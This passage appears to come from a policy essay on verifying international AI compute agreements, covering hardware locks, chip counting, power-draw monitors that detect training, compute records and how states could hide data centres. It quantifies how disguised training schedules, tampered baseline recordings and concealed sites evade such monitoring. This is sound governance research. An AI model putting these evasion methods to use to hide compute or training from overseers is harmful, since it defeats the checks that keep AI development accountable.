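Governments would also have to trust the lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs each build a supervising processor and that the chip work only when both processors agree. One bloc's case would be sealed inside the other's. Testers could take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If somebody had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the testers would have a 63% chance of picking at least one.

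None of this is ready to use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the modules as conceptual. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more optimistic estimate, that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Until then, millions of chips would lack the lock, and a country that can make its own chips could always produce more without it.

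### What inspectors can check without reading secrets

A cap on exempt chips would depend on counting them, which needs no new technology. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says governments could start this immediately if they allowed physical access, whereas most of the methods it surveys need years of research. It also advises against putting AI data centres on sensitive military sites, where inspectors might see things unrelated to AI. Baker and colleagues add that a list of who owns which chips is less sensitive than a record of what the chips are doing.

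Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge a country's nuclear programme. The review considered how technically complex each would be, whether it needed international cooperation, who would support it and how soon it could start. Three of the tools received detailed treatment:

- **A shared database of public information**, such as news reports, patents and hardware shipments, rated highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
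- **Voluntary reporting** beyond what the rules require, rated medium because it depends on developers' willingness.
- **Itemised hardware lists** for each data centre, rated low because no international body exists that could demand them.

This ranking is almost the reverse of how useful the tools would be for military projects. A public database will contain little about a classified run, and a defence ministry has few reasons to volunteer information. The hardware list would help most. It is rated low because no body has authority over developers, not because the list would be hard to make. A dual-key treaty would create such a body.

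#### Power readings

A chip's electricity use could show whether it is training a model or running one. In Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a sensor clamped around the power cable of a single H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software learned the current patterns of permitted work (answering requests and sitting idle) and flagged anything else. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. It also detected all 188 short bursts of training hidden among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds.

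This is impressive for a method that works without reading code or data, but the model had only 168 million parameters and fitted on one chip. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each of 40,000 chips had its own monitor and the same rate held, inspectors would face about 4,500 false alarms an hour.

A dishonest host could also spoil the recording of permitted work that sets the alarm's threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of readings, the system completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would need to control what the chips run during the recording, and the operators of a classified data centre might not let them.

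A single meter for the whole building would be less intrusive. Training makes power use rise and fall about once a second, as thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated power readings and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The best disguise escaped notice in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation for the same result. However, nobody has yet repeated the test at a real data centre with many chips.

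Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation took place, because some operations use far less energy than others. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. A deceptive schedule could hide work equal to at least 41% of a machine's capacity. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, the most a cheat could hide fell to 5.9%. For the 40,000 exempt chips in the example, 5.9% of a year's peak capacity is still about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, or a seventh of Grok 4's total.

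Power monitoring can detect when training starts but cannot tell a dangerous run from a harmless one, so it would be most useful at a military site where the government had promised not to train at all. Some ministries may object even to a power sensor, because researchers have worked out a model's structure from the magnetic signals that chips give off. A government could reasonably insist on a meter that samples slowly and sits at the edge of the site.

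#### Records of computation

The other way to check a declared run is to examine its records. The operator would log what each chip did, and inspectors would repeat a random sample of the work to see whether they got the same result. They would then add up the chip hours to confirm that too few remained for a second, secret run. For classified work, inspectors would have to run these checks on computers that both governments trusted not to leak, a requirement that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". No such computers exist. Until they do, the strongest check on a classified run would be physical monitoring, by people and cameras, of chips that their owner had counted and declared.

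### Why a state's secret site is harder to find

All of these checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. A government can hide a data centre more easily than a company can, because it controls most of the evidence, while a company has to deceive a government that can demand electricity bills and search buildings.

Parshall shows that officials would be well placed to catch a company hiding a training run. A site with only 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. To complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within two years, a company would need about 130 such sites, each hidden behind the electricity meter of a much larger business. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide one. Officials would need to inspect fewer than 3,000 of these a year, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the company's sites within the two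 years. American workplace safety inspectors already make around 30,000 visits a year.

But Parshall limits this conclusion to countries whose grid and meter readings the investigators can trust, and leaves out sites that generate their own power. A state could alter the readings, put its chips behind a military base's meter, build a generator or turn the inspectors away. Aarne and Petrie note that a government may also be able to make companies falsify their records, which weakens the attempt to trace every chip from the factory.

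Foreign observers would have to rely mainly on satellites and spies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because of their large cooling equipment. Below that size, they look like ordinary commercial buildings. Aircraft can see more, but a state can close its airspace. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a government hiding a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s if it actively tried to conceal it.

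A cap of 7,900 exempt chips would be hard to enforce because it is lower than the number that satellites can reliably find. A government could double its military computing power at a single undeclared site with little risk of being noticed from above. Tracing chips to their owners helps. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest. That would leave about a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as the whole state in the example owns.

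Hiding a very large site would still be expensive. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a determined state could put the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, but that the cost would make sense only if concealment were the main aim. A mine would be easier to maintain than an undersea site, and an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier still.

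Whether the expense deterred a government would depend on what it expected to gain. In the simple rule that Parshall uses, cheating is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is less than

gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

If a government thought a secret military model was worth nine times the likely penalty, inspectors would need a better than 90% chance of catching the project to deter it. A much lower chance might be enough to deter a company, because a court can ruin a company that breaks the rules. Other countries have few ways to punish the United States or China so severely.
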